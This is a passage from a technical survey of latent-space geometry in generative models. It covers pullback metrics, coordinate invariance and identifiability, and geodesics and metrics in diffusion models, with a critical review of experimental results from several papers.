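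The methods differed more clearly when used to average ten images. The circular-arc method produced a black cat, while the likelihood-based method produced a tabby. The choice of geometry can therefore change the result, but there is no correct average to compare the results with.

### Perceptual paths for counterfactuals

Zaher and colleagues find their counterfactual images by optimising a path under their robust-feature metric. They start with a straight latent path from the original image to a real image of the target class, such as from a cat to a dog. They then keep both ends fixed and take 200 optimisation steps to minimise the path's energy, the weighted sum of squared feature changes between neighbouring images.

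It then lets the far end of the path move for another 300 steps, adding a penalty if the classifier does not assign the image there to the target class. Every 50 steps, the algorithm multiplies the penalty by five. It also finds the point closest to the original that the classifier already assigns to the target class, makes it the new end of the path, and adds points to restore the path's resolution. The end thus moves gradually from the dog back towards the cat.

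Zaher and colleagues evaluated the final images on several measures besides path length. On animal faces, their method had an FID of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best of four competing methods. FID uses the features of an ordinary network, so it does not directly favour methods that use the robust metric. They also measured whether each altered image lay closer to real images of the target class than to others in robust feature space. Their method averaged 0.74 and no competitor exceeded 0.05, but this measure favours a method that optimises robust features.

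By one measure, root-mean-square pixel distance, a competing method that penalises pixel distance directly produced images closer to the originals, at 0.73 compared with 1.14 for Zaher and colleagues' method. Zaher and colleagues regard the competitor's images as adversarial examples.

Part of the improvement in FID could come from starting with a path to a real image of the target class, which the competing methods do not do. A more direct test would replace only the robust energy with straight-line latent distance, and keep the starting path, the classifier penalty and the shortening procedure.

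## What depends on the choice of latent coordinates

Two generators can produce the same images with the same probabilities from differently arranged latent spaces. Suppose that codes z follow a fixed distribution, called the prior, and that h is an invertible map of the latent space that preserves it, so that h(z) also follows the prior. The generator G∘h⁻¹, which first undoes h and then applies G, has the same output distribution as G, so no amount of data can show which of the two is correct. But their Jacobians can have different singular values and leading directions, and their straight-line interpolations can differ. A measurement that differs between them may reflect the choice of coordinates rather than a property of the data or the outputs.

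### Swirling a latent space

Even in a linear model, different latent coordinates can give the same data distribution. *Differential geometry for generative modeling* (Hauberg, 2025) gives the example of probabilistic PCA, which generates data as x = Az + b plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². If z follows a standard Gaussian, x has covariance AAᵀ + σ²I. Rotating every code z by a matrix R and replacing A with ARᵀ leaves this covariance unchanged, because RᵀR = I. This ambiguity does little harm, since a rotation preserves distances and angles between codes.

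Nonlinear generators allow much larger distortions. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* uses a "swirl" that rotates each code about the origin by an angle of sin(π‖z‖). A simpler version rotates each code by r radians, where r is its distance from the origin. Each circle around the origin then rotates rigidly, and since a two-dimensional standard Gaussian is uniform around each circle, the swirl preserves it.

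Let G be the identity, so that the output is simply the code. Both singular values are 1 everywhere. The generator of the swirled model is h⁻¹, which turns each code back by its radius. Codes farther out turn back further, so a small outward step of length s moves the output outwards by s and also clockwise by rs. A step around the circle still moves the output by its own length. With the outward direction first and the anticlockwise direction second, the Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (−r, 1), and its singular values are

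(√(r² + 4) ± r) / 2.

The singular values of the swirled model's Jacobian are about 1.62 and 0.62 at radius 1, and 3.30 and 0.30 at radius 3. The soft count of dimensions used by Humayun and colleagues falls from 2 at the centre to 1.80 at radius 1 and 1.33 at radius 3. The model's outputs still fill the same flat plane with the same Gaussian distribution as before, but someone who saw only the swirled model might conclude that they lose a dimension far from the centre.

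Straight lines change as well. In the original model, the codes for the outputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) are 1 apart, and their midpoint gives (1.5, 0). In the swirled model, the codes for the same two outputs are 1.68 apart, and their midpoint gives about (1.26, 0.45).

Latent spaces without a fixed prior allow even more freedom in the choice of coordinates. Hauberg points out that an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its data can use any invertible h, because the encoder can apply h and the decoder can undo it with h⁻¹. The same holds for StyleGAN's W if the mapping network is flexible enough to apply h and the synthesis network is flexible enough to undo it.

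### What a change of coordinates preserves

Let D be the Jacobian of h at z. By the chain rule, the new generator has Jacobian JD⁻¹ at the new code h(z), so its pullback metric is (D⁻¹)ᵀJᵀJD⁻¹. A small step Δz in the old space becomes DΔz in the new one, and its squared length under the new metric is

(DΔz)ᵀ (D⁻¹)ᵀJᵀJD⁻¹ (DΔz) = ΔzᵀJᵀJΔz.

The factors of D cancel, so the length is unchanged. They also cancel in the inner product of two different steps, so angles under the metric are unchanged too. In the swirl at radius 1, an outward step of length s becomes a diagonal step of Euclidean length √2·s, but each step has length s under the metric for its own coordinates. Path lengths and geodesic distances are also unchanged, because they are calculated by adding up the lengths of small steps.

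Volumes need one more factor. The new generator's volume factor is √det(JᵀJ) divided by |det D|, while h multiplies the latent volume of a small region by |det D|. The volume of the corresponding outputs therefore stays the same. But local scaling, the logarithm of the volume factor alone, falls by log |det D|. Since h preserves the prior density p,

p(z) = p(h(z)) · |det D|,

so local scaling changes by log p(h(z)) − log p(z). The swirl keeps every code at the same radius, where a Gaussian has constant density, and so leaves local scaling unchanged. Other maps that preserve the prior do not. One that moves the central code of a two-dimensional Gaussian out to radius 1 lowers local scaling there by 0.5, although the image is the same. The density of outputs on the surface, p(z)/√det(JᵀJ), does not change because the two effects cancel.

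The eigenvalues of JᵀJ depend on the choice of latent coordinates because they compare a length in the output with a length in the latent space. The usual equation, JᵀJv = λv, uses ordinary Euclidean length in the latent space, represented by the identity matrix. After a change of coordinates with Jacobian D, the matrix for that same length becomes (D⁻¹)ᵀD⁻¹, but the standard calculation uses the identity again. Solving JᵀJv = λBv instead, where B is the pullback of a second output distance, avoids this problem. Both matrices transform in the same way, so the eigenvalues stay the same. If JᵀJ comes from pixel distance and B from perceptual distance, for example, large eigenvalues correspond to changes that are large in pixels but small perceptually.

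*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) shows how the choice of ruler can affect a calculation on language models. The aim is to find a change to a model's internal activations that achieves a given effect while disturbing the next-word probabilities as little as possible. The calculation combines a pullback metric with a small penalty on the size of the change, and measuring that size requires a ruler on the activations. When Picozzi changed coordinates and transformed the ruler with them, the calculation gave the original direction to within 10⁻¹². Resetting the ruler to the identity in the new coordinates gave a substantially different direction.

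The table summarises the effect of a smooth, invertible, prior-preserving change of coordinates, with the output distance held fixed.

| Quantity | Unchanged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output distribution and density | Yes | h preserves the prior |
| Path length and geodesic distance under the pullback metric | Yes | Factors of D cancel |
| Angle between steps under the pullback metric | Yes | Factors of D cancel |
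| Volume of a set of outputs | Yes | Latent volume compensates for the volume factor |
| Intrinsic curvature | Yes | It depends only on distances along the surface |
| Exact rank of J | Yes | D is invertible |
| Straight-line latent distance and interpolation | No | h can bend lines |
| Singular values of J and eigenvalues of JᵀJ | No | They need a latent ruler |
| Eigenvectors of JᵀJ | No | They need a latent ruler |
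| Soft rank or rank above a threshold | No | It depends on the singular values |
| Local scaling | Not in general | It omits the change in latent volume |

In Local Basis, the method for finding editing directions in StyleGAN, the ranking of directions depends on the coordinates of Z, and the angles between tangent spaces depend on the coordinates of W.

Even the invariant quantities depend on how one measures changes in the output. *Pulling back information geometry* describes the Fisher–Rao metric as a modelling decision, because it follows from the chosen type of output distribution and does not adapt to the data. According to *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025), there is no obvious way to measure these changes for classifiers either. Distances between class scores may capture little useful geometry within a class, because classifiers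 tend to map all examples of a class close to a single point.

### What data can identify

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the model class fix its value. Much of the theory of identifiability comes from independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from observed mixtures of them. When the mixtures are nonlinear, many different sets of independent sources can explain the same observations, and these sets are not just reordered or rescaled versions of one another. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, trace this problem to work by Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues applied the argument to disentanglement. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine which latent axes match the real factors of variation, such as size and colour, unless the model or the training method adds further assumptions.

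Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, work out exactly which changes of coordinates remain possible when generators are one-to-one and share the same set of outputs. Such a change must turn one prior that the model class allows into another, and it must connect two generators that the class allows. In probabilistic PCA, for example, the generators allow only linear maps, and of these only rotations and reflections preserve the standard Gaussian. A flexible neural network removes most of the restriction on generators, so maps like the swirl also become possible.

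The same paper examines which uses of a model give the same result in every equivalent version of it. A common way to demonstrate disentanglement is to move a code by a fixed amount along a latent axis and show how the image changes. Two equivalent models give the same result for every code, axis and amount only if the map between their latent spaces is a pure translation. So for most models this kind of edit is not identifiable.

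Restricting the model can remove the ambiguity altogether. In a triangular generator, for example, the first output depends only on the first latent number, the second only on the first two, and so on, with each output increasing in its own latent number. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that if the prior is fixed, such a model has a unique code for every observation. But the codes are unique only given these restrictions. Ordering the outputs differently would generally give different codes, so their uniqueness does not show that they are the true causes of the data.

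Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, leave the codes unidentified and ask whether the relationships between them can be identified instead. They make four assumptions about smooth generators:

- The latent space is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- Different codes always give different outputs.
- The Jacobian has full rank everywhere.
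- All generators in the class have the same set of outputs.

If two models, a and b, have the same output distribution, the map A = G_b⁻¹∘G_a takes each code in the first model to the code for the same output in the second. Since G_b∘A = G_a, measuring a step in the first latent space gives the same result as moving it to the second with A and measuring it there. Syrota and colleagues conclude that A preserves the pullback metric. Lengths, angles, volumes, curvature and geodesic distances are therefore identifiable.

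They also prove that Euclidean latent distance can serve as the distance along the surface only if the surface has zero curvature. They conclude that any method for identifying Euclidean latent distances must force the generator to be flat. That conclusion seems too strong, because if a model has only one possible code for each observation, the Euclidean distances between codes are fixed even when the surface is curved, although they don't measure distances along it.

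The hardest assumption to meet is that different codes give different outputs. According to Syrota and colleagues, diffusion models and normalizing flows, which are invertible by design, satisfy it, but ordinary VAE decoders are not guaranteed to. Their theorem also does not specify how to measure distance between outputs, though they argue that most data come with units of measurement that suggest a choice. This argument is more convincing for laboratory measurements than for the pixel values of photographs.

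Identifying the metric does not solve disentanglement, because a metric gives the distance between two faces but does not single out one axis for age and another for hair colour.

### How far retrained models disagree

The ambiguity shows up when researchers retrain the same model. Hauberg fitted two VAEs to the same protein sequences, starting from different random weights. The two latent plots had a similar overall structure but also clear differences, and a biologist might draw different conclusions from each. Syrota and colleagues found the same with gene-activity data from different cell types, where the clusters were similar from one run to the next but the distances between them changed considerably.

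Retrained models also differ because they fit the data slightly differently, and no change of coordinates can correct for that. Their decoders differ most where there are few data. In *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024) use these differences to estimate uncertainty. They train one encoder with several decoders, initialised with different random weights, and update one randomly chosen decoder on each batch. The decoders learn to produce similar outputs near the training codes but generally drift apart elsewhere. The average of their metrics serves as the expected metric, which keeps shortest paths close to the data.

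In practice the paths did not follow the data as closely as the researchers had hoped. They suspected that the decoders were too similar, since all of them learn from the same data. They therefore decode neighbouring points on a path with independently chosen decoders. If two neighbouring points have mean outputs μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the average squared distance between them becomes

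‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂).

Using the same decoder for both points would subtract twice the covariance between the two outputs, which almost cancels the second term when the points are close. Without that subtraction, every point in an uncertain region adds to the objective. This keeps paths near the data, but the objective no longer approximates energy under a Riemannian metric. Doubling the number of points on a path roughly halves the sum of the first terms and doubles the sum of the second, so their relative weight depends on the number of points. The objective still uses only decoded outputs and does not depend on the latent coordinates, but the theorem about geodesic distances does not strictly cover it.

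To test the ensemble, the researchers trained VAEs from 30 random seeds and measured geodesic distances between the same 100 pairs of test images each time. For each pair, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 30 distances divided by their mean. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the ensemble's distances varied less than those from the earlier method, which places Gaussian bumps around the training codes. With two latent dimensions, the paired t-statistics ranged from −15.3 to −16.8, where a negative value favours the ensemble. The only such test with 50 latent dimensions gave −6.5, so the advantage was less consistent across pairs.

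The 2025 paper used the same design, with eight decoders per model, to compare geodesic distances with straight-line latent distances. One model was a VAE with a one-to-one decoder and two latent dimensions, trained on three types of handwritten digit. The other was an ordinary VAE with 64 latent dimensions, trained on CelebA faces. Its decoder may map different codes to the same image, although Syrota and colleagues checked that its Jacobian had full rank.

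Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances in both models. The evidence is the large negative t-statistics, −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces. The paper also reports p-values of 1.00, but the null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less, so these values only mean that the test did not reject it. Some of the stability may come from averaging over eight decoders, since the straight-line distances relied on a single encoder.

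A distance can be stable without being useful. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that equals 1 between any two different codes, which is identifiable but almost useless. A stronger baseline is the pixel distance between the two test images, which cannot vary between training runs because it does not depend on the model. The experiment did not test whether geodesic distances carry more information than pixel distances. Geodesic interpolations between faces also looked very similar to straight-line ones, with no visible improvement in the images.

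### Why training favours some coordinates

Training can favour some latent spaces over others that explain the data equally well. A VAE's encoder usually describes each code with a factorised Gaussian, which has a separate variance for each latent axis and no correlations between axes. Kumar and Poole show that this restriction can rule out some of these equivalent models. Suppose the ideal distribution of codes for an image has variances of 0.01 and 0.25 along two latent axes. Rotating the latent space by 45° makes both variances 0.13 and introduces a covariance of 0.12, which a factorised encoder cannot represent. The probability of the data stays the same, but the training objective gets worse. If the two variances were equal, the rotation would make no difference.

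The encoder also shapes the pullback metric. For a β-VAE with unit-variance Gaussian noise on each pixel, Kumar and Poole derive an approximate formula for the best covariance of the codes:

Σ = (I + JᵀJ/β)⁻¹.

With β = 1, a direction that the decoder stretches by a factor of 3 gets a variance of 0.1, and one it stretches by a factor of 1 gets 0.5. If Σ must be diagonal, training favours decoders for which JᵀJ is also close to diagonal, so its eigenvectors tend to line up with the latent axes. Experiments on handwritten digits supported a more general version of this link. When Σ could have correlations only within certain blocks of latent dimensions, JᵀJ tended to develop the same blocks.

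*Only Bayes should learn a manifold* calls a swirled VAE "equally optimal", which is true of the probability it assigns to the data but not always of its training objective. If G is the identity, with the same pixel noise, the ideal distribution of codes for an image is a factorised Gaussian before the swirl and a bent distribution afterwards. A VAE with a factorised encoder would therefore score better on its objective without the swirl. GANs have no encoder to create this preference, but StyleGAN2's penalty on uneven stretching would also favour the original model.

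These preferences do not guarantee the same latent space every time. In a simulation with two latent dimensions, Kumar and Poole found that VAEs with factorised encoders settled on the same axes, apart from their order and sign, as the training objective improved. But they note that Locatello and colleagues had found different degrees of disentanglement in β-VAEs trained from different random seeds. They suggest that some of those models may not have reached the best solution, or that harmless changes in the axes may have affected the disentanglement scores.

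Language models provide broader evidence that training leads to partly similar coordinates. Picozzi gave ten language models the same set of texts and measured how far apart each model placed every pair. The models ranked the pairs similarly when the distances compared next-word probabilities, a measure that uses only the outputs and requires no latent geometry. The average correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers. An invertible linear change to the activations can lower the agreement between activation distances without changing any prediction, provided the next step undoes it, and random changes of this kind did lower it in Picozzi's tests. The correlation of 0.62 therefore results from how the models were trained and built, and is not required by their predictions.

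A measurement that depends on coordinates can still describe a particular trained model. Users draw codes from a particular prior, and optimisers take steps in particular coordinates, so it can matter which steps in that space change the image most. The eigenvalue spectra of GANs are useful in this sense, and a method that relies on them can be tested on the model itself. But this does not show that the spectrum is a property of the data, or that it explains why an image fails. In the swirled model, the largest singular value rises with the radius of the code, so it would predict any fault that becomes more common far from the centre, but the radius would predict that fault equally well.

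## Geometry in diffusion models

Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model has no low-dimensional code to analyse, because its starting noise has as many dimensions as the image or compressed grid it produces. A deterministic sampler still has a pullback metric, but the geodesics of that metric do not follow the data distribution.

### Why the sampler's pullback metric is flat

Let G be a deterministic sampler with an inverse, so that every image comes from exactly one noise code. By the chain rule, a path γ(s) through the noise space has energy

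E = ½ ∫₀¹ ‖d/ds G(γ(s))‖² ds,

which depends only on the path of images x(s) = G(γ(s)). Because G reaches every point of the image space, x(s) can be any path between the end images x_a and x_b, including the straight line

x(s) = (1 − s)x_a + s x_b.

No path between two images is shorter than the straight line x(s) in pixel space, so the geodesic consists of the noise codes G⁻¹(x(s)) that decode to points on that line. It may curve through the noise space, but it always decodes to a cross-fade of pixels. Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) give this proof in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* and conclude that the metric provides no meaningful geometric information. A VAE with few latent dimensions avoids the problem because the straight line between two outputs usually leaves the set of images its decoder can produce.

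The conclusion holds for geodesics but not always for singular values. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.01 along the other. The sampler is then G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01z₂), and its singular values, 1 and 0.01, show that the data are almost one-dimensional. If the data instead filled a thin curved band, the singular values could still show how thin it was, but the geodesics would cut straight across the bend.

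The proof also assumes that pixel distance measures changes in the output. Under a perceptual distance, geodesics would decode to perceptually short paths, though these could still pass through images that the model almost never produces. In a latent diffusion model, the geodesics are straight lines in the compressed grid, and the decoder does not necessarily turn these lines into pixel cross-fades.

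Computation is a second obstacle. A sampler with 50 steps is a chain of 50 functions, so computing a single product Jv means carrying v through 50 network evaluations. In *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Hahm, Lee and colleagues (2024) consider it intractable to regularise the Jacobian of the whole chain during training. They instead add a penalty at individual steps that encourages the map from noisy images to the network's internal features to preserve distances up to a constant factor. A complete sampler could not preserve pixel distances in this way, because its outputs would then follow a Gaussian distribution, as its input noise does.

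### Measuring distance inside the network

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, also analyse one step at a time. Their denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input to a small grid of features, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. If h is the bottleneck's activation for a noisy image x_t, the metric is

J_hᵀJ_h, with J_h = ∂h/∂x_t.

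The metric's leading eigenvectors, found by power iteration, are the directions in which a small change to x_t alters the bottleneck most. Distance is measured in the bottleneck because Kwon and colleagues had found that steps there change an image's meaning roughly linearly.

To edit a photograph, Park and colleagues run the sampler backwards to find its starting noise, then denoise as far as a chosen step t. They pick a leading direction v and replace x_t with

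x_t + γ[ε(x_t + v) − ε(x_t)],

where ε is the network's noise prediction and γ sets the strength of the edit. Denoising then continues as usual. Adding v directly gave similar edits but sometimes left noise in the image. The method needs no training and changes the sample only once.

Edits at the noisiest step, T, changed coarse attributes such as age and species, while edits at 0.6T changed details such as nose colour and facial expression. The leading directions shifted from broad patterns to fine ones as denoising progressed. Park and colleagues also took the tangent spaces spanned by the leading feature directions of 15 samples and measured the Grassmann distances between them. The distances were smallest at T and grew during denoising. As these distances predicted, a direction found for one image transferred well to others at T, but less well at 0.6T.

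Prompts also affected the geometry. Across 50 captions, prompts with similar meanings produced similar tangent spaces, and this relationship was strongest early in denoising. Below about timestep 0.7T, the tangent spaces for different prompts moved closer together, which suggests the text has less influence on later steps.

The evidence for the edits is weaker, since it consists of examples the researchers labelled after seeing them. One direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, and some directions caused abrupt changes in Stable Diffusion. The bottleneck also does not capture everything the U-Net does, because skip connections carry information around it.

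### Metrics from the score function

Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, use the score function s(x_t, t), the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. Their metric is

JᵀJ, with J = ∂s/∂x_t.

In the Gaussian example above, adding noise of variance 0.01 gives variances of 1.01 and 0.0101, so J = −diag(0.99, 99). A step across the data therefore counts as 100 times as long as an equal step along it. The sampler's metric instead shortens steps across the data relative to steps along it. Score-based estimates of local dimension use the same gap between large and small singular values.

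By the chain rule, a path's energy depends only on how the score changes along it, so a geodesic changes the score as little as possible. The score has as many dimensions as the image, so by the earlier argument this metric has zero intrinsic curvature wherever J has full rank. Here, however, geodesics correspond to straight lines in the space of scores, which can be curved paths through the space of images.

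Saito and Matsubara interpolate between two images by converting them to noisy versions at 0.6T, joining these with a circular arc, adjusting the intermediate points for 500 steps to reduce the energy, and denoising the result. They tested this in Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 50 pairs of celebrity faces and 50 of animal faces. They also used the first and third of three consecutive video frames to predict the second, on 21 clips of natural scenes, 56 of people and 26 of buildings and rooms. The strongest competing method was GeodesicDiffusion, which steers paths towards regions of high probability.

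| Path | FID, celebrities | FID, animals | Frame error, scenes | Frame error, people | Frame error, buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in noise | 95.7 | 119.6 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Circular arc | 37.8 | 26.1 | 15.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| GeodesicDiffusion | 36.0 | 25.8 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Score-Jacobian geodesic | 32.5 | 21.0 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Frame error is the mean squared pixel error multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better in every column. The video test is more convincing because it has a correct answer, but the comparison did not include a plain average of the two outer frames, which can have a low pixel error when little moves. The advantage over GeodesicDiffusion was smaller under LPIPS, for example 0.170 against 0.184 for people.

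The comparison with the circular arc may not isolate the effect of the metric. The new method reconstructed the original end images more accurately than the arc did, even though the choice of path does not affect those images. Some of the gain probably comes from adjusting the text prompt to fit the images, which GeodesicDiffusion also does, so GeodesicDiffusion is the fairer baseline.

The same metric can correct classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens a prompt's influence but can make images look unnatural. If Δs is the change that guidance makes to the score, the corrected change Δŝ solves

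(I + λJᵀJ) Δŝ = Δs.

This divides the component along each singular direction by 1 + λσᵢ², so components along directions that lead away from the data shrink most. Saito and Matsubara approximate the solution with four extra network evaluations per step, which makes generation take about three times as long.

On 30,000 images, the correction lowered FID from 14.29 to 13.81 at a guidance strength of 7.5, and from 17.28 to 16.04 at 12.5. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, stayed the same. But reducing the strength from 12.5 to 7.5 without the correction lowered FID more than applying the correction at 12.5 did, to 14.29, and the CLIP score fell only from 0.315 to 0.314. Lowering the guidance strength is therefore a strong alternative to the correction, unless such a small loss of prompt alignment matters.

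### Noise level as an extra coordinate

Karczewski and colleagues replace the deterministic sampler with one that adds fresh noise. Each noisy image x_t then leads to a distribution over clean images, p(x₀ | x_t), and the Fisher–Rao metric measures how much this distribution changes when x_t changes. At the starting noise x_T the metric is almost zero, because x_T contains almost no information about the clean image. They therefore treat the noise level t as an extra coordinate and measure paths through the combined space of (x_t, t), which they call spacetime.

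The metric would be impractical if it required samples from every distribution along a path. But the denoising distributions form an exponential family, a class of distributions with a simple formula for the energy. For noisy images x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε, a path of N points has energy

E ≈ (N − 1)/2 · Σ (ηₙ₊₁ − ηₙ)ᵀ(μₙ₊₁ − μₙ),

where

η = (α_t x_t/σ_t², −α_t²/(2σ_t²)) and μ = (E[x₀ | x_t], E[‖x₀‖² | x_t]).

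The first part of μ is the network's estimate of the clean image. The second part also requires the sum of the diagonal entries of that estimate's Jacobian, which one Jacobian–vector product with a random vector can approximate. The calculation therefore takes one such product per point and no sampling.

Ordinary Gaussians show why these geodesics pass through noise. Under the Fisher–Rao metric, moving a Gaussian's mean by a small amount covers ten times as much distance when its standard deviation is 0.1 as when it is 1. Moving between two images likewise covers less distance where the denoising distribution is broad, so a geodesic adds noise until enough of the first image's detail has gone, then removes noise to introduce the second image's detail. Karczewski and colleagues call the geodesic's length the Diffusion Edit Distance.

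This distance correlated at about −7% with LPIPS and 53% with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, across 20 random pairs of images from each of ten ImageNet classes. It is therefore a poor substitute for LPIPS as a guide to what people see, and the experiment did not test whether it predicts anything that SSIM misses. Computing the distance for a single pair took about six minutes on an A100 processor with the largest model. The result also depends on a chosen minimum noise level, because the distance between two noise-free images is effectively infinite.

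The method did better on a molecular problem, finding likely transitions between two stable shapes of alanine dipeptide. High-energy barriers separate this small molecule's stable shapes. Karczewski and colleagues described the molecule by two angles, computed a spacetime geodesic and used it to guide 1,000 random paths. The paths' peak energy averaged 37.4, close to the lowest possible value of 36.4, compared with 42.5 for the best competing method, a Monte Carlo search.

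That search needed 1.29 billion energy evaluations, while the geodesic method needed 32 million, half of them to create training data. Doob's Lagrangian, a specialised method, reached only 66.2, but Karczewski and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance. With only two angles, one can also calculate the lowest possible barrier numerically, so it remains an open question how useful the geodesic is for larger molecules.

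### Making images more varied

Another option is to leave the noise alone and differentiate with respect to the prompt. Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions*, treat the prompt's embedding c, the list of numbers that represents the text, as the latent code. They compute the leading right singular vectors of

J_c = ∂ε(x_t, t, c)/∂c,

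which are the changes to the embedding that most affect the predicted noise. When generating several images from one prompt, they shift the embedding in a different direction for each image and gradually remove the shift during denoising. For inpainting, where the model fills in a missing region, they count only the changes inside that region.

The most informative baseline is CADS, which adds random Gaussian noise to the embedding, so comparing against it tests whether the choice of direction matters. A third method, TPSO, optimises changes to the prompt's tokens. The researchers generated five images for each of 500 prompts. In each cell below, the first number is the average similarity between images from the same prompt, measured with features from the vision network DINOv2 (lower means more varied). The second is the CLIP score multiplied by 100 (higher is better).

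| Method | Whole images, SD 1.5 | Whole images, SDXL | Inpainting, SD 1.5 | Inpainting, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.595 / 31.40 | 0.690 / 32.00 | 0.893 / 32.00 | 0.908 / 32.21 |
| CADS | 0.547 / 31.25 | 0.637 / 31.77 | 0.874 / 31.93 | 0.892 / 32.04 |
| TPSO | 0.514 / 30.96 | 0.626 / 31.70 | 0.881 / 31.98 | 0.901 / 32.14 |
| Pullback directions | 0.566 / 31.32 | 0.564 / 31.42 | 0.850 / 31.88 | 0.879 / 32.11 |

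For whole images in Stable Diffusion 1.5, random noise gave more variety than the pullback directions. In the larger model SDXL, the pullback directions gave the most variety but the lowest CLIP score, so stronger random noise might have produced the same trade-off. The pullback directions succeeded most clearly at inpainting with SDXL, where they gave more variety and a higher CLIP score than random noise. Part of that improvement may come from how the method chooses the size of each shift, which it does by comparing the predicted images' DINO features.

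In one example, Dehayem Kenfouo and colleagues also compared their directions with those of Park and colleagues. The bottleneck directions mostly produced local changes, and larger steps caused distortions. The prompt directions changed the meaning of the scene more broadly, though large steps also reduced image quality.

### Preference tuning

Developers often fine-tune image models on pairs of images for which people have stated a preference. Diffusion-DPO, a common method, rewards the model for predicting the noise in the preferred image more accurately than a frozen reference copy does, and penalises it for doing so on the rejected image. It measures each prediction error δ by its squared length. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace this with

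‖δ‖² + λ‖Jᵀδ‖² = Σ (1 + λσᵢ²)(uᵢᵀδ)²,

where J is the Jacobian of the reference model's noise prediction, with singular values σᵢ and output directions uᵢ. Errors in sensitive directions therefore count more. The aim is to stop fine-tuning from pushing images off the data manifold while leaving more freedom to move along it. One extra pass through the reference model per image gives a random estimate of the new term.

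On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method beat Diffusion-DPO in 63% of comparisons on a standard set of prompts, averaged over four automatic scores. FID fell from about 20 to 16.65 during training, whereas it rose with Diffusion-DPO. Training took 113 hours instead of 206, mainly because it needed fewer steps. In a study of SDXL, 40 participants preferred the method's images for realism in 78% of comparisons.

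The gains are substantial, but they may not come from the geometry. In the 16,384-dimensional latent space that Wang and colleagues examined, roughly the first 12,000 singular values lay between about 1 and 10. With λ = 0.8, the new term multiplies the squared error in those directions by between 1.8 and 81, so it makes the penalty much stronger overall as well as changing how it varies by direction. Setting λ to zero removes both effects, so it cannot separate them. A better control would multiply the squared error by the same average factor in every direction, but the published ablations do not include one.

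### Which latent spaces suit diffusion

A latent diffusion model also depends on the autoencoder that supplies its compressed images. Some autoencoders reconstruct images well but produce codes that a diffusion model struggles to learn. Gu, Mardani and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry*, study this through the smallest average squared error that any denoiser could achieve. For codes with k dimensions and noise of variance τ, this error is

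MMSE = τk − τ²I, where I = E‖s‖²

is the Fisher information, the average squared length of the score. As the noise increases, the error grows at the rate

dMMSE/dτ = k − 2τI + τ²R, where R = −dI/dτ = E‖∂s/∂x‖²

and the last norm sums the squares of all the Jacobian's entries. R is therefore the average trace of Saito and Matsubara's metric. A large R means that the score varies sharply from place to place, which Gu and colleagues treat as a penalty for geometric complexity.

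They then bound how much an encoder can change R near a point. Removing a direction in which the data do not vary lowers τ²R by exactly 1 if the data lie on a flat surface. τ²R can also change if the encoder stretches the data surface unevenly or bends it, or if the surface is already curved. An encoder that nearly preserves local distances and bends the surface little should therefore keep R close to its expected value.

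Gu and colleagues compared four latent diffusion models of ImageNet with JiT, a model that works directly on pixels. RAE and RAEv2, whose codes are features from pretrained vision networks, had I and R closest to JiT's. They also had the best FID, at 2.43 and 2.37, compared with 3.50 for REPA-E and 7.95 for SiT. But REPA-E and SiT had lower R, which on its own would mean a smaller complexity penalty. The results therefore suggest that closeness to the pixel model, rather than a low R, predicts quality, though the comparison includes only four models and they differ in more than their geometry.

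I and R are intended for judging a latent space before training a diffusion model on it. But Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their scalable estimates of I and R generally need the score from an already trained model, and with such a model one can generate images and measure their quality directly.

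## Separated data and abrupt changes in output

A continuous generator turns an unbroken path between two latent codes into an unbroken path between their outputs. Such a path joins any two codes in a Gaussian latent space, so the outputs form one connected set. The data, however, could form separate clusters, or modes, such as handwritten 0s and 1s with no valid digits in between. A generator trained on these digits must either leave out one cluster or produce some samples in the gap.

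### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the data are single numbers, half of them in a cluster below −1 and half in a cluster above 1. The latent code z is also a single number and follows a standard normal distribution. A continuous generator that produces both clusters has to cross the gap between them, which has width 2. If it stretches latent distances by at most a factor of 20, the crossing takes up a latent interval at least 2/20 = 0.1 long. For the two clusters to be equally common, this interval must be centred on z = 0. The probability of drawing a code from it is

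Φ(0.05) − Φ(−0.05) ≈ 0.04,

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number is less than a. So at least about 4% of samples fall in the gap.

The generator could reduce this share by crossing the gap where codes are rare. With the interval centred on z = 2, only 0.5% of samples fall in the gap, but 97.4% belong to one cluster and 2.0% to the other. If the crossing moves further out, the generator eventually stops producing samples from the rarer cluster, which is a form of mode collapse.

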